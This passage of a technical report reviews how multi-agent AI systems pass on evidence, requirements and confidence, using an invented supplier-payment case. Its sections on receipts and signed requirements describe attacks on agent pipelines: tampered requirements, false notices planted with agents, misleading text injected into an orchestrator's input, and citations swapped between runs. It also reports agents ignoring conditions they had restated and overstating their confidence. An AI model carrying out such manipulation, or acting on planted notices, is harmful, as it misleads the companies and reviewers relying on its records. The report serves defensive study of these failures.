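The hospitals introduced training and supervision along with the new form. In the nine-hospital study, trainees attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-play session, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Posters and a logo promoted the programme. In the 32-hospital study, outside mentors coached each hospital for about 18 months. Neither study can separate the effect of the five parts from the effect of the training and supervision, so a company can't expect a 23% drop in errors from adding five fields to its agents' handoffs.

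Compliance should be easier with software, because a harness can reject every handoff that lacks an action list or a contingency plan, and this check won't lapse after a year. But a harness can't easily assess whether the contents are good. The closest equivalent to a senior doctor's feedback would be to have a person regularly read a sample of handoffs, compare them with the traces and correct the agents' instructions.

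The receiver's restatement is the most promising part to copy, though it needs some changes. A doctor who hears a wrong restatement can correct it from direct knowledge of the patient. But if the handoff to the payment agent leaves out the phone call, the agent's restatement will match the faulty handoff. The harness or the sending agent should therefore compare the restatement with the original payment rule.

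An agent can also restate a condition correctly and then ignore it, much as some successors redid an address update that their notes marked as finished. The restatement should name the next tool call and the condition that must be met first, so that the harness can block the call until then. None of the agent experiments described here tested this kind of restatement. Researchers could test it more cleanly than hospitals can, by freezing an unfinished task and running it many times from that point with and without the restatement.

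## Experiments on signed requirements and linked evidence

A harness can hold a payment until the log contains a confirmation. The hold protects the company only if it enforces the right condition and the logged confirmation is good evidence that someone met that condition. Two experiments from 2026 are relevant here. One linked each claim an agent made to the source passage and the run behind it. The other turned a user's requirements into signed conditions that software could check.

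### Support and influence

In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish support from influence, since a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without justifying it. A reader can check whether a source supports a claim by comparing the two texts, without knowing anything about the agent. To find out whether the source influenced the claim, someone has to remove the source, run the agent again and see whether the result changes.

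For the Norvik invoice, the signed delivery note supports the claim that 400 crates arrived, even if the agent never opened the note. The emailed request for a new account led to the change in the supplier file, but it doesn't support the claim that Norvik owns the account.

An ordinary log is not enough to answer either question. It may show that the agent opened the delivery note before answering, but the answer might have been the same without the note. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link by its origin. The harness records an "instrumented" link, such as which tool call produced which result, as the event happens. A person or a model adds an "inferred" link later, after reading the texts or rerunning the agent. The agent itself provides a "declared" link, usually as a citation in its answer.

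Declared links are the weakest, since an agent can cite a passage that it never used or that doesn't say what the agent claims. An agent's stated reasoning has the same weakness. The survey recommends evaluating logged links and judged links separately, because a single accuracy figure would mix facts with opinions.

### Tying a claim to its source and its run

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) addresses a gap between citations and logs, in which both can pass inspection even though a citation is attached to the wrong answer. Suppose the invoice agent runs twice in one week. On Monday it finds that Norvik delivered 400 crates, and it cites delivery note 8814. On Tuesday it checks a second invoice for another 400 crates and finds no delivery note, but a faulty program attaches Monday's citation to Tuesday's answer. A reviewer who opens note 8814 will find the quoted words, and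 every hash in Tuesday's log will match, so the company may pay for crates that never arrived.

To prevent this, the receipt records four things together:

| Part | What the receipt contains | For Monday's delivery claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The logged event and text field that contain it, its character positions and a hash of its exact words | "Norvik delivered 400 crates", in the final answer |
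| Source | Document, passage, character positions, exact quote and a hash of the text | "400 crates received", in delivery note 8814 |
| Run | One hash over the ordered list of events, up to and including the answer | Monday's run |
| Version | The version of the document that the agent received, and whether it had permission to read it | Note 8814 as it stood on Monday |

The software then combines them:

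joint hash = H(run hash, claim hash, claim position, source references, run and version details)

To check a receipt, another program compares the claim with the text at the recorded position in the saved answer. It also rereads the source, recomputes the hashes and rejects the receipt if anything differs. A receipt from Monday's run would fail on the answer from Tuesday's run because the two runs have different hashes.

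The researchers tested this with 1,280 substitutions, 128 of each of ten kinds. For example, they attached receipts to different claims, actions or runs, or replaced the source with another version. The joint check detected 1,275 of the substitutions. The table compares the joint check with simpler records on four kinds of substitution.

| Record | Different claim | Different source passage | Different run | Different source version |
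|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation only | 10.9% | 71.1% | 2.3% | 64.1% |
| Log only | 3.1% | 1.6% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Citation and separate log | 18.0% | 73.4% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Citation and log with the same run number | 22.7% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
| Joint receipt | 99.2% | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |

Adding a shared run number takes little effort and catches most swaps between runs. It still misses more than three quarters of the substituted claims, because nothing in the record points to the exact words in the answer. Hu and colleagues also removed their seven checks one at a time. Each time, the software caught only 1.6% to 6.3% of the substitutions that the removed check was meant to catch, so the other checks did not make up for its absence.

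The paper doesn't explain the five misses, each in a different category. The misses are odd because the checks compare exact positions and hashes, so they should catch any substitution that changes one of those values. The paper also doesn't explain why the checks rejected about 0.3% of valid receipts. The released package includes one small two-event case that outsiders can replay, but recomputing the main results requires data from outside the package.

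Each receipt takes up 1,876 bytes, compared with about 11,200 bytes for a log, and the software writes and checks it in less than a millisecond. Rerunning the agent to see whether it produces the same events takes about 17 seconds.

### Valid receipts for unsupported claims

In a separate test, Hu and colleagues altered each of 16 valid receipts in ten ways. Nine damaged the record's structure, for instance by changing a quote, removing the evidence or reordering the events, and the software rejected all 144 of the resulting receipts. The tenth left the structure intact but used a claim that shared words with the passage without following from it, and the software accepted all 16 receipts altered this way.

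It did so because of the simple rule it used for support. The rule accepts a claim if the passage contains it word for word, ignoring capitals and spacing, or if the passage contains at least half of its different words:

shared words ÷ different words in the claim ≥ 0.5

Suppose an agent claims "Norvik confirmed the account ending 7702" and cites a log entry that reads "Norvik has not confirmed the account ending 7702". All six words of the claim appear in the entry, so the claim scores 6 ÷ 6 and passes.

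The researchers chose this rule because anyone can repeat it exactly, and they report its result separately from the integrity checks. They then compared it with three better support checks on 384 pairs of claims and passages. Two people labelled each pair independently, and a third resolved their disagreements. One of the better checks, the "conflict-aware" guard, adds several rules to the word count. Every number, name and date in the claim must also appear in the passage, and the claim and the passage must not contain opposite words from a fixed list. Of the other two checks, one uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and the other uses a general language model as a judge.

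| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted, new kinds of error | Supported claims accepted | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt, no support check | 93.8% | – | 99.0% | 0.04 ms |
| Shared words | 32.3% | 34.9% | 88.5% | 0.06 ms |
| Inference model | 14.6% | 15.6% | 87.0% | 6.84 ms |
| Language model as judge | 12.0% | 12.5% | 88.5% | 730 ms |
| Conflict-aware guard | 7.3% | 9.4% | 85.4% | 0.23 ms |

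The first row matters most to anyone who reads receipts. A reviewer who treated a valid receipt as proof of the claim would have accepted almost 94% of the unsupported claims.

The guard's lead over the language model is less secure. The rates correspond to 14 and 23 mistakes among 192 unsupported claims, so another sample could reverse the order. The guard's list of opposites also has only 23 pairs. Fifteen are colours, such as red and blue, and none covers the word "not". Under the published rules, the guard would apparently accept the false claim about Norvik's confirmation, because the name and the account number both appear in the log entry. The test on new kinds of error did include negated sentences, but Hu and colleagues report only the combined rate. A company should therefore test a support check on its own typical errors before relying on it.

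A test with working agents separated integrity from support most clearly, because the researchers switched receipts and support checks on and off independently. With neither, 28.8% of unsupported claims got through in the agents' answers, and adding only receipts did not change that figure. Adding only the conflict-aware guard cut it to 9.1%, and using both cut it to 7.5%. The agents completed between 71% and 73% of tasks in every setup.

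All of these results assume that the recorder, the program that runs the agent and logs what it observes, works properly and doesn't falsify entries. A false entry would still verify, as it would in a hash chain. The design also lacks signatures, so someone who could replace the whole saved file could recompute its hashes. For companies that can't trust the recorder, Hu and colleagues suggest an outside anchor, such as a signed log that the software writes while the agent is working.

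With a trusted recorder, the version check catches citations to outdated versions of documents, a common problem. In tests with documents that changed over time, the strongest configuration rejected 189 of 190 such citations. It also rejected 190 of 192 passages that the agent had no permission to read. For Norvik, the version check could reject a citation to the supplier file from before the 14 September change.

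### Requirements as conditions that software can check

Chen and colleagues built a similar link between a user's requirements and an agent's final decision. Their tests used small, synthetic tasks covering computer access, financial approvals and new vendors. Each task had three settings, two mandatory requirements and some preferences. The researchers chose the preferences so that an agent that had lost the key requirement would violate it by following them. An orchestrator read the request and wrote a handoff for two workers. Each worker proposed values for some of the settings, and a final agent combined the proposals.

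In the signed version, the orchestrator copies each requirement word for word and writes a condition beside it. The invented payment rule for Norvik might become:

quote: "No payment to an account changed in the past 30 days without confirmation by phone"

condition: if days since change ≤ 30 and pay = 1, then phone confirmed = 1

The harness discards any condition whose quote doesn't appear in the request, then signs the list. It checks the signature before the workers start and later tests the final decision against every condition. If the decision breaks one, the final agent gets one chance to correct it. If the correction fails, the system refuses to act.

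The researchers preregistered the study by fixing their hypotheses and analysis before running any model, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. After seeing the first results, they added two more models and several tests, but they fixed the plan for each addition before running it.

The main measure was the "unsafe commit", a decision that the system carries out even though it breaks one of the original requirements. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 48 tasks in each row.

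| Situation | Unsafe: JSON handoff, no check | Unsafe: unsigned list with checks | Unsafe: signed list with checks | Refusals with the signed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 39.6% |
| Altered requirement between agents | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| False notice to one worker | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| False notice to the final agent | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 41.7% |

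Across the three attacks, the signed list cut the average rate of unsafe commits from 69.4% to 9.0%. The signature helped only when someone altered a requirement between agents, and that result was certain in advance because the software rejects every altered list. Against the false notices, the unsigned list did just as well, so the improvement there came from checking the conditions.

Much of the gain also came from the system refusing to act. Without an attack, the system decided correctly in 43.8% of tasks with either the JSON handoff or the signed list. The signed list mostly turned wrong decisions into refusals. That may be worthwhile for a payment, which someone can still approve later, but it leaves work for that person.

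Two other models did not show the same gain when there was no attack. Unsafe commits rose from 2.8% of tasks with the JSON handoff to 11.1% with the signed list for gpt-oss-20b, and from 8.3% to 16.7% for gemma-4-12b, because the software enforced conditions that the orchestrator had written incorrectly. Correct decisions by gpt-oss-20b also fell from 97.2% to 63.9%, largely because it produced no usable list in 8 of 36 tasks. The signature still stopped every altered requirement with both models. Chen and colleagues did not test any flagship model, so a company that uses one can expect protection against tampering but not necessarily fewer ordinary mistakes.

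The researchers also compared code with a language model as the checker, giving both the same signed list and the same decision. Of 61 wrong decisions by Qwen3-8B under the false notices, the code flagged 48 (78.7%) and the language model flagged 36 (59.0%). On 28 correct decisions, the language model's false alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the code's. The other two models made too few wrong decisions for a useful comparison. The researchers did not try a stronger checking model or a different prompt.

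The tasks favoured code because every requirement fitted a simple formula over whole numbers. Code can check that the log contains "phone confirmed = 1", but not whether the person who answered the phone at Norvik understood the question. Someone still has to read or listen to the evidence to judge that.

### Errors made before signing

The code missed 13 of the 61 wrong decisions because it compares each decision with the signed list, and the list can be wrong. To measure the effect of errors in the list, Chen and colleagues replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one. Unsafe commits by Qwen3-8B fell to zero in every situation, and correct decisions without an attack rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. So all the remaining unsafe commits depended on mistakes the orchestrator made before signing.

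Copying the words exactly did not prevent these mistakes. Qwen3-8B correctly captured 85.1% of the requirements, but 54 of the 139 items that passed the harness's checks were preferences the model had listed as mandatory, each with a genuine quote. In the Norvik case, a model could turn "accounts would like to pay by 25 September" into a strict deadline. If nobody at Norvik answered the phone by then, the deadline would conflict with the payment rule, and the system would refuse every possible decision.

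An attacker can also cause such errors on purpose. The researchers added a misleading sentence to the text that the orchestrator read before it wrote the list. The quote check offered no protection because the added sentence was in the text. The rate of unsafe commits with the signed list rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. In each of these unsafe commits, the list was already wrong when the harness signed it. All 129 signed lists from this test had valid signatures.

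Chen and colleagues propose eight checks to run before signing, and they tried six of them on the stored runs. One requires each quoted requirement to contain a word such as "must" or "only". Another, the completeness check, looks for every sentence in the request that contains such a word and blocks the signature unless the list of requirements covers them all. Together, the six checks blocked all 76 unsafe commits from the test with the misleading sentence, and the completeness check flagged every one. Telling the software which text came from the user and which from elsewhere made no difference.

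The checks also refused many requests that nobody had attacked:

| Requests without an attack | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before signing | 22 of 48 (45.8%) | 4 of 36 (11.1%) | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |
| Of these, would have ended in an unsafe commit | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Would have ended in a refusal or failure anyway | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Would have ended in a correct decision | 4 | 1 | 0 |

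The refusal rates overstate the drawbacks of the checks. Of the 34 refusals, only five blocked a correct decision, while 16 prevented an unsafe one. But a person would still have to deal with all 34.

The benefit is probably overstated too. The researchers took some of the word lists for these checks from the fixed sentences they used in the attack, and one program generated all the requests. They call the result a best case and did not test attackers who change their wording to get past the checks.

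They also recommend that a person confirm the list before an irreversible action, but they did not test this. For routine payments, confirmation could take fairly little effort. The rule about new bank accounts is the same for every invoice, so Jonas Weber, the finance manager, could approve its wording and condition once, when the company adopts the rule. The orchestrator would then not need to extract it from each request.

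### Separate fields for integrity and truth

In both experiments, the software could confirm that certain words came from a certain text. It could not confirm so easily that a passage supported a claim or that a condition matched its quote. If a record has only one field marked "verified", readers can't tell which of these checks took place. For the invented Norvik payment, separate entries might look like this:

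| Question | Who or what answers it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the record? | Software, using hashes and signatures | No change found |
| Are the quoted words in that version of the source? | Software | Yes: supplier file, version of 14 September |
| Does the source support the claim that the account details changed? | Marta Ruiz, who read the file | Yes |
| Does any source support the claim that Norvik owns the new account? | Marta Ruiz | No: nobody has reached Norvik by phone |
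| Does the signed condition match the payment rule? | Jonas Weber, when the company adopted the rule | Yes |
| Does the current decision meet the condition? | Software | Yes: the payment is on hold |

The third and fourth rows cite the same supplier file but have different answers, so the company needs a support entry for each claim, not for each document. Each entry should also name the method used to check support. A "yes" from the shared-words rule is much weaker than one from the conflict-aware guard, which let through about a quarter as many unsupported claims in the tests by Hu and colleagues. If nobody has checked support, the entry should read "not checked", because a blank next to a valid signature could easily be mistaken for approval.

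## Stated confidence and named uncertainties

An agent often has to pass on a claim before anyone can check it. It can attach a stated confidence, which is the probability that the claim is true, or a named uncertainty, which is a specific thing it doesn't know or hasn't checked.

### What a confidence figure must refer to

On a payment record, "confidence: 0.9" could be the agent's confidence that the invoice is genuine, that the payment tool will work, or that the whole task will succeed. A reviewer can test the figure later only if it refers to one specific claim that will turn out true or false. The record should also identify the evidence the agent had seen and the method that produced the number.

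A single action can have two different confidence figures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates confidence that the current step is right from confidence that the whole attempt will succeed. An agent may choose a sensible next step in a task that will probably fail. Hathidara prefers the second figure for long tasks, because many steps can be reasonable at any point but the attempt either succeeds or doesn't.

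The method used to get a confidence figure matters because the same model can give different numbers when asked in different ways. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the researchers made a separate call after each answer and asked how likely it was to be correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100 with no reasoning. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) take the figure from a small trained model that uses signals from the agent's entire run. A record should distinguish an agent's own estimate from one that other software calculated.

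### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims prove true. Of the claims it states at 0.9, about 90% should be true. The Brier score measures the error in each figure:

Brier score = average of (stated confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Suppose an agent makes 100 claims at 0.9 and 70 prove true:

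(70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) ÷ 100 = 0.25

If it had stated 0.7 for the same claims, it would have done better:

(70 × 0.3² + 30 × 0.7²) ÷ 100 = 0.21

No other single figure would have beaten 0.7. If a share p of the claims is true and the agent always states c, the score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The first part is 0.21 here whatever confidence the agent states. The second part is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true rate, and stating 0.9 adds 0.04. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules. The average absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, because it would reward exaggeration. It would be 0.42 for an agent that stated 0.7 but only 0.30 for one that claimed certainty every time.

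Confidence figures can be well calibrated and still not be useful. An agent that states 0.7 for every claim is perfectly calibrated in this example, but a reviewer can't use its figures to decide which claims to check. Suppose a second agent states 0.9 for 60 of the claims, of which 54 are true, and 0.4 for the other 40, of which 16 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.15 because it separates claims that are more likely to be true from those that are less likely.

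Two other measures recur in the research. Expected calibration error groups claims by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, giving larger groups more weight. The agent that always stated 0.9 has an expected calibration error of 0.2. AUROC measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

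It takes many outcomes to test whether an agent's high confidence is accurate. An agent that states 0.97 for 100 independent claims should be wrong about three times, but even if its figure is correct, it has about an 8% chance of being wrong six times or more. Someone also has to record how each claim turned out. If claims above a confidence threshold skip review, the company may never find out which of them were false, so it should still check a random sample of them.

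### How well agents predict their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of coding problems that usually require changes to several files. After an agent wrote a fix, another agent built on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct. In a second version of the test, the instructions told this reviewer to look for bugs first. For comparison, the last column, calculated for this report from the success rates, shows the Brier score a reviewer would get by giving the model's actual success rate as its estimate every time.

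| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate | Brier score | Brier score when looking for bugs | Brier score for the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

Each of the three models would have scored better if it had ignored the fix and given its past success rate as its estimate. A company with records of earlier outcomes could therefore put that rate beside the agent's estimate. Newer models have since replaced these three, so the size of the gap may have changed.

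The reviewer saw more than an agent that had only read the task and the project files, but it was slightly worse at ranking the tasks by their chance of success. AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix reassures the reviewer. In one task, the agent gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer gave 82% after seeing a tidy fix that failed.

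When told to look for bugs, GPT lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad fixes (0.11 and 0.12), so the instruction made it more pessimistic but no better at telling them apart. A standard mathematical rescaling of its original estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug search cut it only to 0.30. Such rescaling corrects the numbers but leaves their order unchanged. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad fixes than for good ones, though again the difference could be due to chance.

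*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that web search and similar tools systematically make agents overconfident, because the material they retrieve is often unreliable. An agent that found three web pages about a supplier may therefore be more confident than it should be.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. Hathidara rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for confidence figures that matched the final outcome of each attempt. In simulated household tasks, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate. In tests on recorded runs in three environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

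Some of that ranking ability came from the step number and the length of the agent's output. A predictor given only those two reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 on the same three environments, beating or matching the trained confidence on two of them. After Hathidara removed the effect of both, the trained model still did better than chance. It mostly learned which tasks it was likely to fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A payment agent with this ability might recognise a difficult type of invoice but miss a mistake it had just made.

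### Combining confidence across steps

If a task needs five steps, each has a 0.9 chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If a record gives 0.9 confidence for each of five steps and errors are independent, the whole task can still fail about 40% of the time. But agents that work together often share a source, which makes their errors dependent. If all five agents rely on the same supplier file, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that every step succeeds could be as high as 0.9. If each error occurs in a different run, that chance could be as low as 0.5. The five confidence figures alone are not enough to narrow this range.

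If each confidence figure is the chance that a step is right given that all the earlier steps were, multiplying the figures gives the chance that every step is right. Agents rarely state their confidence this way, so a record should keep the separate figures and the sources for each.

Shared sources matter even more when agents appear to confirm each other. If three agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a bank account and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly accept it once in 1,000 times. If they all read the same forged letter, all three could wrongly accept it once in ten times.

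Models can also make the same errors without sharing a document. Before the coding work began, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed in 87% of tasks on whether a fix would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini's average estimate then was 99%, so agreement nearly always meant that all three expected success. When told to look for problems, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of those shared predictions were right, so a manager would have better reason to trust their agreement.

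### How a handoff hides a close decision

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how doubt can vanish even if every agent passes on its decision correctly. Suppose an agent is choosing between three search queries:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm choice | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
| Near-tie | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

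The search tool receives the same text in both cases. The next agent can judge whether the query looks sensible, but any score it calculates from the query alone must be the same for both. Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when a doubtful decision becomes a complete tool call or a neat data field and the next agent trusts it too much. Here nobody wrote the doubt down, whereas in the experiments by Sun and colleagues a reviewer had written down a blocker and the handoff then weakened it.

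To measure how much doubt survives a handoff, they had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions need facts from several sources. The model searched the web and answered each question 20 times. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and calculated

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. The result is zero if all 20 answers agree and rises as they spread across more groups. High-entropy questions counted as uncertain. The researchers then tested how well a second program could identify these questions from what the first agent passed on.

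| Passed on | AUROC | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a text description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The text description preserved much more than the score did, which supports including words as well as a number. But the paper doesn't explain how the researchers produced either one, so better scores or descriptions might have changed the gap. The share of correct classifications is also hard to interpret because, by one strict definition, 79% of the questions in a related analysis were uncertain. If the same definition applied here, a program that always answered "uncertain" could have done about as well as the text description.

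The test measured how much a model's answers disagreed with each other, not whether they were wrong, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would count as certain. The second program also only classified questions and didn't act on them. Shi and colleagues report in a chart that several models were less overconfident when given an uncertainty signal, but say little about how they tested this.

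The doubt still had to be passed on, because how hard a question looked did little to indicate whether its answer was uncertain. For questions labelled easy, 78% of answers were uncertain, compared with 82% for medium and 77% for hard.

### Passing on the model's internal state

Shi and colleagues argue that a score discards too much information, while a detailed explanation takes a lot of work to read and is easy to phrase badly. They propose passing on "latent uncertainty", numbers from the model's internal calculations that reflect its uncertainty before it settles on an answer. In a follow-up paper, *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses such numbers to revise an answer when new evidence arrives.

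The first agent reads evidence that the next one will never see. It passes on a list of candidate answers, a probability for each, and up to 64 numbers per candidate from its internal state. The receiver then gets new evidence, and a small trained network updates the probabilities:

mixed support = (1 − α) × inherited probability + α × probability from new evidence

new probability ∝ mixed support × e^ρ

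Here α sets how much weight the new evidence gets, and ρ raises or lowers each candidate's probability based on the evidence and the internal numbers. The software then rescales the results to add up to 1. On one statistics question, the first agent gave the wrong answer D a probability of 92%. After the receiver saw a worked solution, it gave the correct answer B 77%, and a later check raised this to 87%. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results.

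The tests used Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions: BoolQ, StrategyQA, mathematics from MMLU, and HotpotQA. LProp gave the best answers in all eight combinations of model and question set. It also used 61% fewer tokens on average than AUQ, a method that keeps confidence and explanations as text and has the agent reflect on them. Training may explain part of LProp's lead, because its update network was trained on between 512 and 4,096 questions for each set.

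A more useful comparison for record-keeping used the same model, Qwen3-8B, and the same evidence throughout, but varied what the first agent passed on. The table shows how often answers were correct.

| Question set | Before new evidence | Probabilities only | Text summary of at most 128 tokens | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (1,000 questions) | 709 | 781 | 825 | 840 |
| StrategyQA (480) | 313 | 320 | 352 | 361 |
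| MMLU mathematics (314) | 281 | 282 | 285 | 287 |
| HotpotQA (512) | 245 | 242 | 254 | 263 |

Across all four sets, full LProp added 203 correct answers, the text summary 168 and the probabilities alone 77. So a short text provided most of the benefit in a form people can read. But the text summarised the first agent's evidence without listing the agent's doubts, so the experiment can't show how well named uncertainties would have worked.

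A human reviewer can't tell from 64 internal numbers whether a bank account is doubtful and someone should phone the supplier. Even another agent may be unable to use the numbers, because LProp ties them to one model and its trained network, and many commercial models don't expose their internal state. A company that archived the numbers would probably need to keep the same model and network to interpret them years later.

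Shi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the handoff. Agents that run on the same model may benefit from passing internal numbers to each other, but the record also needs the evidence and open questions in words. A written explanation may not faithfully describe what drove the model, though a reviewer can at least check the facts it mentions.

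### How receivers respond to doubt

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) found that in group discussions, confident agents had more influence and unsure agents switched to the majority answer more often. This was partly sensible, because the confident agents also tended to be more competent. But *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that the length of an argument, its rhetoric and the apparent expertise of other agents also affected the agent making the decision. An agent may therefore give a long, fluent handoff more weight than its evidence deserves.

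Verbal hedges such as "probably" are easy to read but hard to compare. According to *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), models largely agree on which phrases express more certainty, but attach different probabilities to the same phrase. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that a model's confidence when it uses a given hedge also changes with the task. If one agent writes "likely" for a 60% chance and another reads it as 85%, the second may skip a check that the first thought necessary.

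A company can still measure afterwards how often an agent's hedged answers were right. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) defines the confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. If an agent wrote "probably" in 200 answers and 130 were right, "probably" meant 65% for that agent on those tasks. The figure may not hold for another model or another kind of work.

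*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied on an AI system more or less depending on how confident it seemed, and reliable expressions of doubt could improve their accuracy. The effect depends on how the system presents the doubt. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for individual words or word fragments, for relations within an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking individual words as uncertain made people agree with the AI more often. When people saw uncertainty about relations, they clicked fewer links, searched the web less and reported relying on the AI more, although they did not agree with it more. A list of doubts could have a similar effect on an approver, who might assume that somebody had already checked everything else.

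*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can act on a particular kind of doubt. A single low confidence score can mean that the task is difficult or that the user left something out, so Matsnev had agents give two figures, one for confidence in the next action and one for whether the request was incomplete. If the second reached a threshold, the software made the agent ask for clarification.

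Half the tasks lacked important details. Matsnev measured F1, which rewards an agent for asking when it needs to and penalises unnecessary questions. Averaged over five models on household tasks, F1 was 73% higher with the two figures than with one method that used a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with another. Some of the gain may come from the automatic rule, which the single-score methods lacked. The second figure identified only the kind of doubt, not the missing detail.

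None of these experiments gave the same receivers the same doubt expressed as a number, as a hedge and as a named gap, and a direct comparison still seems to be missing. Researchers could run one by freezing a task that contains a hidden problem, handing it over with the doubt expressed in each form, and counting how often the receiver makes the right check. They should repeat the test with a groundless doubt to see how often the receiver makes a needless check.

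### What each kind of entry allows

A named uncertainty is more useful in practice than a confidence score because someone can resolve it. A company can assign the question "Does this account belong to the supplier?" to a person, set a deadline and close it when the answer arrives. It can't do the same with "confidence: 0.6", because the number doesn't identify what is missing.

In CHAP, an agent could send such a question as a whisper. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a customer who has two active orders but mentions cancelling only one. If the agent gave only a low confidence score, a person would have to review the whole case to find the ambiguity.

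A confidence score is more useful than a list of doubts for deciding what to check first. A company that receives 400 invoices in a day and has time to check 40 can start with the lowest scores. The number of doubts listed for each invoice would be a poor guide, because one serious doubt may matter more than five small ones. Hathidara found that the trained agent's success rate was about 4.3 times the average in the 10% of steps where it was most confident.

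Scores also allow a company to set thresholds that reflect what an error would cost. For an €18,400 payment with a 0.97 chance of reaching the right party, the expected loss is

0.03 × €18,400 = €552

At 97% confidence, an €18,400 payment carries an expected loss of €552, assuming the company would lose the full sum if the payment went wrong. A phone call that costs €10 and reliably catches the error is therefore worthwhile. For a €50 payment at the same confidence, the expected loss is €1.50, so the call isn't worth making. This calculation depends on the stated confidence being calibrated. If such payments actually went wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss on the €18,400 payment would be €1,840.

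A company can score an agent's confidence figures once it knows the outcomes, so the record should keep the original figure when new evidence arrives and add the revised one with its own time and evidence. If an agent changes 0.6 to 0.99 after a successful phone call and overwrites the first figure, nobody can find out whether its estimates before such calls are accurate.

Stated confidence and named uncertainties work best together. An agent might record a confidence of 0.8 in its claim about who owns an account, and add that the figure isn't higher because nobody has phoned to confirm it. A manager can then use the number to help decide how urgent the case is, and a colleague can make the call.

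### Doubts that fit every task

If a form always requires an uncertainty, an agent can enter one that applies to every task. For example, the sample note by KC and Budathoki lists uncertainty about whether the change preserves existing behaviour, which would fit almost any change to any program. The note also records that a particular test still fails on an edge case, which gives the next agent a much better place to start.

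Kaddour and colleagues found that a drop in an agent's confidence can reveal little about whether its work will succeed. They asked agents to estimate their chance of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each coding task. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but by almost the same amount whether the fix worked or not. By the third estimate, Claude's average was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. A manager who stopped work whenever an agent became doubtful would have stopped successful and unsuccessful attempts alike.

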